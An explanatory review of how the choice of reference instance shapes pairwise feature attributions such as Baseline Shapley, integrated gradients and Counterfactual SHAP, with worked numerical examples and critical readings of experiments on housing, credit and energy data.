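# Choosing reference instances for pairwise feature attribution on images, text and graphs

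## What is pairwise feature attribution, and what does the reference do?

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input with several features, such as the floor area, age and location of a house, and returns a number, such as a price. An attribution method then gives each feature a number for its share in that prediction. Developers use these numbers to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence, and people who have to act on a prediction, such as loan officers, can use them as reasons.

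Pairwise feature attribution explains a model's prediction for one input by comparing it with the prediction for another input, called the reference. It subtracts the reference's prediction from the explained input's prediction and divides the difference among the features that differ between the two inputs. The reference matters because a feature's share in a prediction means little without a known comparison. If a house's floor area "adds 50,000 dollars" to its predicted price, that amount is relative to some other floor area and depends on which one. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace the need for a comparison to the way people assign blame, which involves imagining the outcome without the suspected cause. A reference can be a real record, such as a house that sold last month, or an artificial one. A common artificial reference is a null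 baseline, an input that should carry no information, such as a black image.

"Pairwise attribution" can also refer to a different task, explaining why a model scores two inputs as similar. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2022) does this for image search.

### The Shapley value

A common way to divide the difference is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a rule for splitting the payout of a cooperative game among its players. In the machine-learning version, features take the place of players and the prediction takes the place of the payout. Let the features join one at a time in a random order, and note how much the prediction changes when feature $i$ joins. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

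$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. The sum is over every set $S$ of features that excludes $i$, including the empty set, and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, so the term in brackets is the change in output from adding $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the proportion of the $n!$ orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

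The rule is appealing because, for a given $v$, it is provably the only one with four properties that seem fair. The attributions add up to the whole difference (efficiency), a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero (dummy), two features with the same effect get the same attribution (symmetry), and the attributions for a sum of two games are the sums of the separate attributions (linearity).

The difficulty is in choosing $v$. A game can go ahead with a player missing, but a model with 40 input columns cannot run on 39, so something has to replace the missing values. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) showed that different replacements give very different attributions, all of them valid Shapley values. Marginal sampling takes the replacements from randomly drawn records. Conditional sampling draws only from records that agree with the explained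 input on the features in $S$, which keeps the filled-in inputs realistic but can give very misleading attributions. Suppose every value in the explained input is unique in the dataset, as easily happens with continuous measurements. Then whichever feature joins $S$ first leaves the explained input as the only matching record, and that feature gets credit for the whole difference. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model does with it. *RelShap* (2026) still treats the choice of fill-in data as one of two design decisions that anyone computing Shapley values must make, along with the choice of which feature sets to evaluate.

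Pairwise methods fill the gap from a single reference:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\; r_{N \setminus S})$$

The model is $f$, the explained input is $x$ and the reference is $r$. The model receives a hybrid input, which takes the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $r$. The value of $v$ is $f(x)$ when all features are present and $f(r)$ when none are, so the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(r)$.

Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley and argue that the freedom to choose $r$ is useful. For example, when a model refuses someone a loan, attributing the refusal to the applicant's age is of little practical help. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age receives no attribution, and all of it goes to features the applicant could change, such as education. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge, however, that somebody has to select the reference and keep it in mind when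 reading the result, and that sometimes no single reference is compelling.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two features, $a$ and $b$, and computes $f(a,b) = 2a + 3b + ab$. The input we want to explain is $(3, 2)$, and the model's prediction for it is 6 + 6 + 6 = 18.

The reference (1, 2) has a prediction of 2 + 6 + 2 = 10, which leaves a difference of 8 to divide. It has the same value of $b$ as the input being explained, so $b$ is a matched feature, and swapping it between the two changes nothing. The reference (1, 0) has a prediction of 2, which leaves a difference of 16. Two features can join in only two orders, and the table gives the change in the prediction at each step.

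| Reference | Order of joining | Change when $a$ joins | Change when $b$ joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | $a$, then $b$ | 10 → 18: 8 | 18 → 18: 0 |
| (1, 2) | $b$, then $a$ | 10 → 18: 8 | 10 → 10: 0 |
| (1, 0) | $a$, then $b$ | 2 → 6: 4 | 6 → 18: 12 |
| (1, 0) | $b$, then $a$ | 10 → 18: 8 | 2 → 10: 8 |

With the reference (1, 2), averaging over the two orders gives 8 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. With the reference (1, 0), it gives (4 + 8)/2 = 6 to $a$ and (12 + 8)/2 = 10 to $b$.

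In both comparisons $a$ goes from 1 to 3, but its attribution is 8 in one and 6 in the other because of the product term $ab$. Raising $a$ by one unit adds $2 + b$ to the output, which is 4 when $b$ is 2 and 2 when $b$ is 0. With (1, 2) as the reference, every hybrid input has $b$ = 2, so the method measures the step in $a$ only at that value. With (1, 0), half of the orders measure the step while $b$ is still 0. Both attributions are correct. A matched feature gets no attribution itself, but its value sets the conditions under which the method measures all the others.

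Without the product term, $a$ would receive 4 both times. More generally, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) explain in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that in an additive model, where each feature contributes separately, the effect of changing one feature does not depend on the values of the others. The less additive a model is, the more the reference's values for the other features matter, and image and language networks are far from additive.

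### Integrated gradients and embeddings

Exact Shapley values need the model's output for every subset of features, $2^n$ evaluations in all. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, $n$ is 10,000, and exact computation is out of the question. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a cheaper way to divide the same difference. A gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when one feature changes very slightly. Their method moves from the reference to the explained input in a straight line, all features changing together, and adds up the gradients on the way:

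$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha (x - r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model's input is the reference, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the explained input, and in between it is a blend of the two. The factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from the reference to the explained input, so a feature with the same value in both again gets zero. The attributions again add up to $f(x) - f(r)$. In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line and checks that the total is close to this difference. For a strongly nonlinear translation network, the inventors used between 100 and 1,000 points.

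On the worked example with reference (1, 0), the gradient for $a$ is $2 + b$, which rises from 2 to 4 along the line and averages 3. Multiplying by the step of 2 gives 6. The same calculation gives 10 for $b$. These results match the Shapley values because the two methods agree on functions built only from sums and products of different features. They can differ on other functions. For a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with reference (0, 0) and explained input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole change of 1 to the first feature, because it is the smaller one all along the line. The Shapley value gives each feature one half, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

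The two methods also run the model on different inputs. With a black image as the reference, integrated gradients uses versions of the photograph at different brightness levels, while the Shapley value uses copies in which some pixels are replaced with black. These copies may be off-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. In that case, the model's output on them may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary inputs.

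Integrated gradients requires a model with usable gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees, and features that can change gradually. Words can't change gradually, but a neural network for text first turns each word or word fragment into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it, and the straight line can run between these vectors. Sundararajan and colleagues used the all-zero vector as the reference for text. They concede that it corresponds to no valid text, but argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. A network can also represent a whole image, sentence or molecule by one embedding, and the distance between two such embeddings then serves as a measure of how similar the inputs are.

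### The deletion test

There is no list of correct attributions to check a method against, so a popular substitute is the deletion test, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) defined for image classifiers in *RISE*. The test replaces pixels with a constant colour, from highest to lowest attribution, and records the probability of the original class after each replacement. If the highest-ranked pixels are the ones the classifier relies on, the probability drops early and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test instead adds the real pixels to an empty canvas in the same order, so a large area is good.

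In the worked example, the attributions against (1, 0) rank $b$ above $a$. Replacing $b$ first takes the prediction from 18 to 6 and then to 2, while replacing $a$ first takes it from 18 to 10 and then to 2. The prediction therefore falls more steeply when the higher-ranked feature is replaced first.

The test has its own reference, the values that replace missing pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion, because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred patch from its surroundings. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because a classifier may label an oval region of real pixels on a plain canvas as a balloon.

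Hama and colleagues extended the test to pairs of real observations, the case that matters most for pairwise attribution. Because the prediction need not fall towards zero in this case, they measured the area between the curve and a straight line connecting the two predictions. They tried it on house prices in Bangalore, with real houses as references. For each house they explained, they found the 20 closest houses that differed from it in at least 12 of 38 features, then chose the one with the most different predicted price as the reference. They used close houses to limit unrealistic hybrids and required many differing features to make the attribution problem hard.

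They also proved that ranking by Shapley value does not always give the best score. Suppose three features raise a prediction by 3, 2 and 1 on their own, but the effects of the first two overlap by 1.5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. For insertion, though, adding the third feature before the second gives a better score, because it postpones the overlap. So a poor score does not prove that the attributions are wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues had also pointed out that in this kind of test, a score may drop simply because the altered image is unlike anything in the network's training data.

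### Pairwise Shapley Values

Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, gave the pairwise approach its current name and defined it more precisely. All three were at the property company Zillow, and they based the approach on the work of home appraisers, who find a comparable house that sold recently and adjust its price for the differences. They use the same value function as Baseline Shapley but add a procedure for choosing the reference, which should be a real record close to the explained input.

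They compare three selection rules. The random rule takes any record from the dataset and serves as a control. The similar rule takes a record close under a general measure, such as Euclidean distance or cosine similarity (based on the angle between two vectors), and requires no knowledge of the subject. The comparable rule chooses a record using criteria from the field, which for houses are the time of sale, location, size and condition.

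One reason to choose a close reference is that mixing two similar houses is less likely to produce a house that could not exist, such as a studio flat with five bathrooms. Another is that a close reference shares many values with the explained input, and these matched features, called "dummy pairs", drop out of the explanation and make it shorter.

The definition also implies that swapping the explained input and the reference reverses the sign of every attribution without changing its size. In the worked example, explaining (1, 0) against (3, 2) gives −6 and −10. If the two inputs differ in only one feature, that feature receives the entire difference in the model's output. Xu and colleagues checked this on 500 homes by changing the floor area in steps of 50 square feet, up to 250 in either direction, while keeping all other features fixed. The pairwise method attributed the whole change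 in price to floor area, whereas conditional sampling spread the change over other features that had stayed the same.

Matched features can also reduce computation. Swapping a matched feature doesn't change the hybrid input, so evaluations that differ only in matched features are duplicates. With $m$ matched features out of $n$, the number of distinct evaluations falls from $2^n$ to $2^{n-m}$. If 15 of 20 features match, it falls from 1,048,576 to 32. Xu and colleagues describe this reduction but did not implement it. They used KernelSHAP, an approximation that evaluates a sample of feature subsets and fits a linear function to the results. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco describe KernelSHAP in *PolySHAP* as a leading way to avoid evaluating exponentially many subsets.

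### The housing experiment

The main test of the method used sales of single-family homes and townhouses in King County, Washington. The model was a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, with training sales from January 2020 to October 2023 and test sales from December 2023. Its median error was about 11% of the price. (Xu and colleagues also used two sets of molecules, polymers and drug candidates, in the form of table columns.)

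Existing attribution methods can disagree widely. For one house of 1,360 square feet, marginal sampling estimated the effect of floor area at −97,000 dollars and conditional sampling at −316,000. Both methods average over many fill-in values, so neither figure comes with a specific floor area to compare against. A pairwise explanation compares a house with a single comparable house. In one example, the house has 430 square feet less, which lowers its predicted price by 27,000 dollars, and its traffic-noise level is 2 units lower, which raises the price by 38,000. This seems easier to follow, and an appraiser could dispute each item.

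To compare methods across many houses, attributions for floor area were converted into dollars per square foot. For the pairwise methods, the attribution was divided by the difference in floor area between the two houses. The other methods gave a separate attribution for each house, so one was subtracted from the other before dividing, which means the two groups of figures were not calculated in quite the same way.

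| Source of the missing values | Mean, dollars per square foot | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random reference | 190.50 | 135.21 |
| Similar reference | 188.91 | 138.87 |
| Comparable reference | 188.96 | 138.72 |
| Marginal sampling | 172.08 | 238.74 |
| Conditional sampling | 233.55 | 244.03 |
| Zeros | 94.74 | 249.76 |

The three selection rules give almost the same mean, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the choice of pair. They support this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions rather than their means. They report no significant differences among the pairwise rules, but their table of p-values contradicts this. Random against comparable references gives p = 0.00041, and random against similar references gives p = 0.00016. Both are well under the 0.01 they cite when they call the other methods significantly different from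 one another. Only similar against comparable, at p = 0.0184, is above it. The differences are small in practical terms, less than two dollars in the mean, and a large enough sample will make a small difference significant.

A more important reason for caution is that the near-equal means are averages over many pairs, for one feature, and an average can stay the same while the explanation of each individual house changes. In the worked example, $a$ was worth 4 per unit against one reference and 3 against the other. The standard deviations of around 135 to 139 dollars are large enough to allow such changes, although some of the spread must come from real differences between houses, and these figures do not separate the two. The comparable house above works out at about 63 dollars per square foot, a third of the average. This variation matters to someone who wants to know why their own house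 got its valuation, because their question is about one pair.

Similarity does make a visible difference when attributions are compared with the effects one would expect. The authors measured how often an attribution had the expected sign: more floor area and a higher building grade should raise the price, more traffic noise should lower it, and a matched feature should get zero. The pairwise methods did best on all three features, partly because they give zero to matched features by definition. Within the pairwise method, the rank correlation between feature differences and attributions, measured for several features that should raise the price, generally rose as the reference became more similar. This is the best evidence in the study for choosing a close reference over a random one, but it shows only that the explanations look sensible. If a model had learned an implausible relationship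 between floor area and price, a faithful explanation should look implausible too, and the authors make the result conditional on a model that has learned the expected relationship.

The pairwise method took 0.08 seconds to explain one house, compared with 1.83 seconds for marginal sampling and 1.71 for conditional sampling. A reference made of zeros also took 0.08 seconds, so the speedup comes from using one reference instead of a hundred sampled records, and any single reference would provide it. The search for a similar record is a separate step that, according to the paper, can run independently of the Shapley calculation. The 0.08 seconds probably doesn't include that search.

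Xu and colleagues did not run a user study, so their claim that the explanations are more interpretable rests on examples and the measures above. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this matters. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, saw explanations from eight Shapley variants over 3,735 case reviews. No variant made their decisions more accurate, but several made participants more confident. The variant that filled gaps with zeros had the best deletion score, yet participants rated it among the most confusing. None of the eight used a similar real record as its reference. Such a reference might work better for readers, but this has not been tested.

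The paper acknowledges that its method describes how a model's predictions vary with its inputs, not what would cause a house to sell for more. It also notes that a suitable reference may be hard to find in data with many features or mostly empty ones, and that an unusual input may have no close neighbour, which makes its explanation less reliable. All of the experiments used tables. The paper suggests that the method could extend to images, text and graphs once someone defines a similarity measure for each, with a similar photograph or a sentence of similar meaning as the reference, but it leaves this to future work.

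## Should the reference differ in outcome, and is one enough?

People who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. A student who gets a B+ from automatic grading software wants to know why the work didn't get an A−, so comparing it with every submission in the course wouldn't help. Merrick and Taly (2019) use this example in *The Explanation Game* to argue that the person asking should choose references that fit the question.

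Psychological research found that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the general form of this contrast as "Why P rather than Q?", where P happened and Q did not. In pairwise attribution, P is the prediction $f(x)$ and Q is $f(r)$, so the choice of reference determines Q. Many Shapley methods use the model's average prediction as Q by default. Kumar and colleagues object that there may be no possible input with that prediction. For instance, a classifier that returns probabilities close to 0 or 1 might average one half, which nobody would expect for any particular case.

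Merrick and Taly show that attributions can depend on the outcomes of the reference instances, using a five-feature model of loan defaults. The model gave a high-income applicant a risk score of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. Compared with all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. Compared only with accepted applications, whose average score was 0.05, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, together about a third of the total attribution. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both cases. A reader who saw only the first explanation would have concluded that income and credit score had nothing to do with the rejection.

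### What an average over references hides

Both of those explanations used many references. Merrick and Taly call the calculation with one reference a single-reference game (it is the same as Baseline Shapley), and they prove that the attribution against a whole distribution $D$ of references is the average of the single-reference attributions:

$$\phi_i(x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(x, r)\bigr]$$

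The proof uses linearity, which means that the Shapley value of an average of games is the average of their Shapley values. The value function for the distribution is an average of single-reference value functions, so marginal sampling gives an average of pairwise explanations. This doesn't hold for conditional sampling, because the records it draws from change with the set of features present.

Averaging attributions over several references can hide large differences between them. Take again the model $f(a,b) = 2a + 3b + ab$ and the input (3, 2), where the prediction is 18, and compare this input with two references, one with $a$ below 3 and one with $a$ above 3.

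| Reference | Its prediction | Difference to divide | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 6 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| (5, 1) | 18 | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| Average of the two | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The attribution of $a$ is at least as large in magnitude as that of $b$ in every comparison, but it averages to zero, so someone who saw only the last row would think that the model ignores $a$.

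This happened with real data when Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of 3 rentals over the dataset, while temperature had 47. Yet the hour of the day had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the single-reference games. Its attribution was positive against some references and negative against others, as one would expect, because the time of day can make a reference hour quieter or busier than the one being explained.

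Averaging over randomly drawn references also introduces sampling error. With $N$ references whose attributions have standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval for the average is the sample mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 references, the mean attribution for the hour was −10 and the interval ran from −36 to 15, so even the sign was unknown. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. But a narrow interval only means that the average is precise, and here it is still misleading.

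Merrick and Taly address this by computing the single-reference attributions first and then grouping the references that give similar ones. They tested this on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, using a well-educated person with a surprisingly low score. Education received an attribution of −0.01 against the whole dataset, but −0.47 against one group containing 2.1% of the references. Another group contained 4.4% of the references and had an average score of 0.99. Against that group, capital gains explained the low score, with an attribution of −0.70. A reader could reasonably want either explanation, but the average over the whole dataset doesn't show them.

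### References with the same outcome

The reference (5, 1) in the table has the same prediction as the explained input, so the attributions sum to zero. They still show that the lower $a$ and the higher $b$ exactly offset each other. For houses, a comparison like this could show how much extra floor area offsets a noisier street in the model's valuation. This would help an appraiser check the model, or help an owner understand why a smaller house nearby has the same valuation.

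A same-outcome reference is much less helpful when the two inputs are nearly identical, since there is then little to attribute. This was true of the largest group in the income example, 55% of the references, whose members were similar to the person in question and also had low scores. No feature received an attribution of more than 0.02 in either direction. A rejected applicant who wants to know what separated them from the people who got a loan needs a contrasting reference instead.

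Requiring a different outcome still leaves much of the choice of reference open. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the model's yes-or-no decision, coded as 1 or 0, in place of its score, so attributions against a contrasting reference sum to 1. In an example adapted from that paper, the decision is 1 if $x_1 = 1$ and either $x_2 = 1$ or $x_3 = x_4 = 1$. The explained input has six features, all equal to 1.

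| Features that are 0 in the reference | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | $x_5$ | $x_6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $x_5$ | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the paper's own example. The feature $x_1$ gets the largest attribution because no hybrid input keeps the decision without it. The feature $x_5$ differs from the reference but gets no attribution because the model never uses it. The other two references also lead to a decision of 0. The attribution of $x_1$ is 7/12, 1 and 0 across the three references.

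The references in the last two rows are "maximally sparse", which means that undoing any of their changes brings back the original decision. The paper proves that with such references every differing feature gets an equal share, so the Shapley calculation adds nothing to a plain list of the differences. In experiments on two credit datasets and one income dataset, switching to maximally sparse references changed the ranking of features considerably. The rank correlation between the old and new Shapley explanations was between 0.43 and 0.84, where 1 would mean the same order. Sparse references are easier to read, but they can be less realistic because they keep only the changes needed to change the decision and drop others that would normally accompany them.

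Regression has no classes, and two houses almost never have exactly the same predicted price. Nearly every reference therefore differs in outcome, and one has to decide how large the difference should be. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, writes the condition for a contrasting reference $r$ as $f(x) = f(r) + \delta$, where someone has to choose the gap $\delta$. One can also split the outcomes into two ranges, such as average and above-average credit scores, and take references from the other range. Hama and colleagues avoided a fixed gap by looking among similar houses for the most different predicted price, while the appraisers' approach does not use the predicted price. The same choice arises for sentences, where the reference can come from the same class or another one, and for face images, where its label can be near or far from that of the image being explained.

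### Counterfactual SHAP

For a classifier, the references can be instances that are close but have a different outcome. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a method called Counterfactual SHAP. The method is named after counterfactual explanations, which show people a similar case that the model decided differently.

For each rejected applicant, the method finds the 100 nearest training records that the model would accept. To measure distance, it converts every value to its quantile, roughly the share of training records with a lower value, and adds up the differences over all features. This gives income in dollars and a count of accounts comparable weight. The 100 records serve as the background, the set of references the method averages over. The attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score of these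 neighbours. If the neighbours' scores are close to the acceptance threshold, the total is roughly the amount by which the applicant missed it.

A Shapley value doesn't show whether a feature should go up or down. Two applicants can have the same attribution for a feature even if one would need to raise it and the other to lower it. Counterfactual SHAP therefore also reports whether the neighbours' average value is above or below the applicant's.

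Albini and colleagues tested the explanations by simulating users who act on them. A simulated user changes only the few features with the highest positive attributions, moving them in the suggested direction until the model's decision flips. One version of the user changes these features in proportion to their attributions, and another divides the change among them at random. The size of the change is the total shift in quantiles. The score is the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change than a rival method, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

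The strongest competing method drew its references from all records with the other outcome, regardless of distance. The comparison with this method covered neighbour counts from 1 to 1,000 and used up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset. The table gives the scores for users who could change up to three features.

| Number of neighbours | Home-equity credit | Lending Club loans | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
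| 1 | −18.1 | −5.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 17.8 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 1.8 | −26.6 |

Albini and colleagues conclude that between 10 and 100 neighbours work best, depending on the dataset, and that using only one is much worse. They suggest that an explanation based on too many neighbours is no longer specific to the applicant, while one based on too few describes the decision boundary poorly. Much of the improvement comes from the first few extra neighbours; on the home-equity data, going from one to three raised the score by 19 points, and going from three to ten added only 6.

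However, when users could change only one feature, Counterfactual SHAP did worse than the rival method on both credit datasets at every number of neighbours. The rival also had no directions of its own, so the authors supplied them from the overall correlation between each feature and the labels. Some of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage elsewhere may therefore come from its more specific directions rather than its closer references.

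### One reference or many?

This seems to be a problem for pairwise explanations, which use one reference by design. Watson also argues against relying on a single contrasting case. The nearest case may be only marginally closer than the next, and measurement error or a slightly different training set could reverse their order, so presenting it alone suggests more certainty than there is. But he also says that nobody can make sense of dozens or hundreds of contrasting cases without a summary, and he proposes summarizing them with Shapley values computed over the whole relevant set.

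A reader can inspect a single reference. For example, a homeowner can look up the comparable house that Xu and colleagues would use and object that it has a new roof. An average over 100 neighbours is not a real house that the homeowner could look up. Averaging also tends to lose the short explanations that matching features allow, because a feature the model uses will usually get some attribution unless it matches in all 100 neighbours.

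Neither side's result refutes the other's, because the experiments measured different things. Albini and colleagues measured how little a simulated user had to change to reverse a decision. A single accepted neighbour is a poor guide to this, because it marks only one point beyond the decision boundary, and a smaller change may cross the boundary elsewhere. Xu and colleagues measured whether attributions for house prices matched expectations. Their task had no decision to reverse, and the simulated users did not need to understand why two particular cases had different outcomes.

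Whether one reference or several is better therefore depends on the question. "Why did this house get a higher valuation than that one?" specifies a single reference, and averaging in others would answer a different question. "What would have got me the loan?" has many possible answers, and the evidence favours using several close neighbours, perhaps ten. A developer can offer both, because the average in principle requires the single-reference attributions, though fast algorithms may skip them. Showing a few of these beside the average, as Merrick and Taly suggest, would reveal whether they agree.

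Kumar and colleagues doubt that either kind of explanation is a good basis for action. Even against a desirable reference, a Shapley value averages the effect of changing a feature over many hybrid inputs, and only one of those effects is the result of the person changing that feature alone. In the worked example, $a$ gets 7 against the reference (1, 1), but lowering $a$ from 3 to 1 while leaving $b$ at 2 reduces the prediction by 8. The direction can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues describe a model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$ and a person with $x = 1$. The attribution against the average prediction is positive, which might encourage the person to raise $x$, but any move from 1 lowers the score. The directions reported in Counterfactual SHAP only partly address this second problem, because they are based on the average position of the neighbours.

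### Pairing many inputs with many references

So far, each input has had its own search for references, but sometimes a group of inputs must be paired with a group of contrasting references. For example, some algorithms generate a set of counterfactuals for a whole group of rejected applicants without assigning any counterfactual to a particular applicant. In *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, You, Bian and Cao (2024) pair them using optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total distance between matched items is as small as possible. They call their attribution method p-SHAP.

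The method looks for a coupling, a table of weights $p_{ij}$ that gives the extent to which input $x_i$ is paired with reference $r_j$. No weight can be negative. Each row must add up to the weight $\mu_i$ of its input, and each column to the weight $\nu_j$ of its reference, so every input gets a partner and no reference goes unused. Among all couplings that satisfy this, p-SHAP takes the one that minimises

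$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - r_j \rVert^2 \;+\; \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} p_{ij} \log\frac{p_{ij}}{\mu_i \nu_j}$$

The first sum is the average squared distance between partners. The second penalizes couplings that concentrate on a few pairs, with a strength $\varepsilon$ that the user sets. The penalty makes the computation faster and the pairing less sharp.

Suppose there are two inputs, A = (1, 1) and B = (4, 1), and two references, P = (3, 1) and Q = (4, 4), each with weight one half. The squared distances are:

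| | P = (3, 1) | Q = (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 4 | 18 |
| B = (4, 1) | 1 | 9 |

A nearest-neighbour search would compare both inputs with P, but a coupling has to use Q as well. Pairing A with P and B with Q gives a cost of (4 + 9)/2 = 6.5. Pairing A with Q and B with P gives (18 + 1)/2 = 9.5, because A and Q are far apart, even though B and P are the closest pair. Without the penalty, p-SHAP therefore pairs A with P and B with Q.

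The attributions for B depend entirely on which reference it is compared with. B differs from P only in the first feature, so a comparison with P would give that feature the whole difference in predictions. The optimal coupling compares B with Q, which differs from it only in the second feature, so the second feature receives the whole difference. With a penalty of $\varepsilon = 3$, B's weight is split 73% on Q and 27% on P, and its attributions are the average of the two single-reference explanations, weighted in those proportions.

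Other methods correspond to particular choices of coupling. Baseline Shapley puts all of an input's weight on one reference, and marginal sampling draws references from a fixed distribution regardless of the input. Counterfactual SHAP uses the distribution of references that the counterfactual search produces for each input.

You et al. evaluated p-SHAP by how few changes it takes to alter the model's predictions. They generated a set of contrasting references with an existing algorithm, computed attributions, and used these as probabilities for choosing which values in the original inputs to change. They replaced each chosen value with the value from the reference paired with that input, or with a weighted average if there were several, then measured how much of the gap between the original predictions and the references' predictions had closed. They used four datasets, 12 types of model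 and five algorithms for generating references. In the table below, random pairing means that each input was matched with an arbitrary reference.

| Dataset (number of features) | Changes to close 80% of the gap, random pairing | Same, optimal transport | Changes to close the whole gap, optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (9) | not reached | 1.70 | 3.13 |
| Hotel bookings (29) | 10.63 | 2.50 | 4.44 |
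| Reoffending, COMPAS (15) | 2.58 | 1.25 | 2.45 |
| Home-equity credit (23) | 2.73 | 2.35 | 7.75 |

Closing 80% of the gap took 13% to 25% of the changes in the original references, and closing all of it took 26% to 45%. None of the other pairings in this comparison closed the whole gap on any dataset, including one that spread the weight evenly over all references. But the size of the advantage varies a lot, and on the home-equity data random pairing needed only slightly more changes to reach 80%.

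The paper also gives a theoretical reason for using optimal transport. If a model's output can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the gap between the original and target predictions is at most $L$ times the square root of the average squared distance between partners. Optimal transport minimizes this limit. The argument doesn't cover decision trees, whose output jumps at each split, and several of the 12 model types consist of trees. It also doesn't show that the features with the highest attributions are the best ones to change, and the evidence for that is experimental.

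Some algorithms record which input each reference came from, so one can use these true pairs, but pairing by optimal transport sometimes did better. On German credit data, where You and colleagues could compute the best possible set of changes, the true pairs came close to it with one algorithm for generating references, but with nearest-neighbour references both pairings fell short of it. They describe the best way of pairing as an open question. Their measure is closer to Albini and colleagues' than to Xu and colleagues', because it scores explanations higher when they lead to a different prediction in few steps and doesn't test whether anyone finds the pairs convincing.

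### Similar references for time series

All the experiments described so far in this comparison of one reference with many used tables. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (Noorchenarboo and Grolinger, 2025) used time series. Its neural networks forecast a building's electricity use from the previous 48 hours, with 10 features for each hour, such as temperature, time of day and past consumption. An hour counts as an anomaly if the forecast is unusually far off. To explain the forecast for that hour, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger took as references the 100 training windows most similar to the preceding 48 hours, whatever their outcome, and compared the results with those from randomly chosen references.

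They measured similarity with a weighted version of cosine similarity:

$$S(c, x) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i\, x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i c_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (w_i x_i)^2}}$$

Here $c$ is a candidate reference and $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. A random forest trained on the same data gives each feature an importance score, and $w_i$ is the exponential of that score. This is meant to make important features count for more, but the effect is probably small. A feature with no importance still has a weight of 1, and for one of the networks on the household data the highest weight, that of the most recent electricity reading, was only 1.352.

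The main result is that attributions varied less. For each of five buildings and five explanation methods, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger calculated the standard deviation of the attributions across all detected anomalies. It was lower with similar references in all 25 combinations, by 38% on average, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. For KernelSHAP the figures were:

| Building | Random references | Similar references | Reduction | p-value |
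|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.050 | 0.028 | 44.0% | 0.009 |
| Factory | 1.214 | 0.360 | 70.3% | below 0.001 |
| Medical clinic | 0.126 | 0.081 | 35.7% | 0.028 |
| Shop | 0.034 | 0.023 | 32.4% | 0.567 |
| Office | 0.219 | 0.105 | 52.1% | 0.002 |

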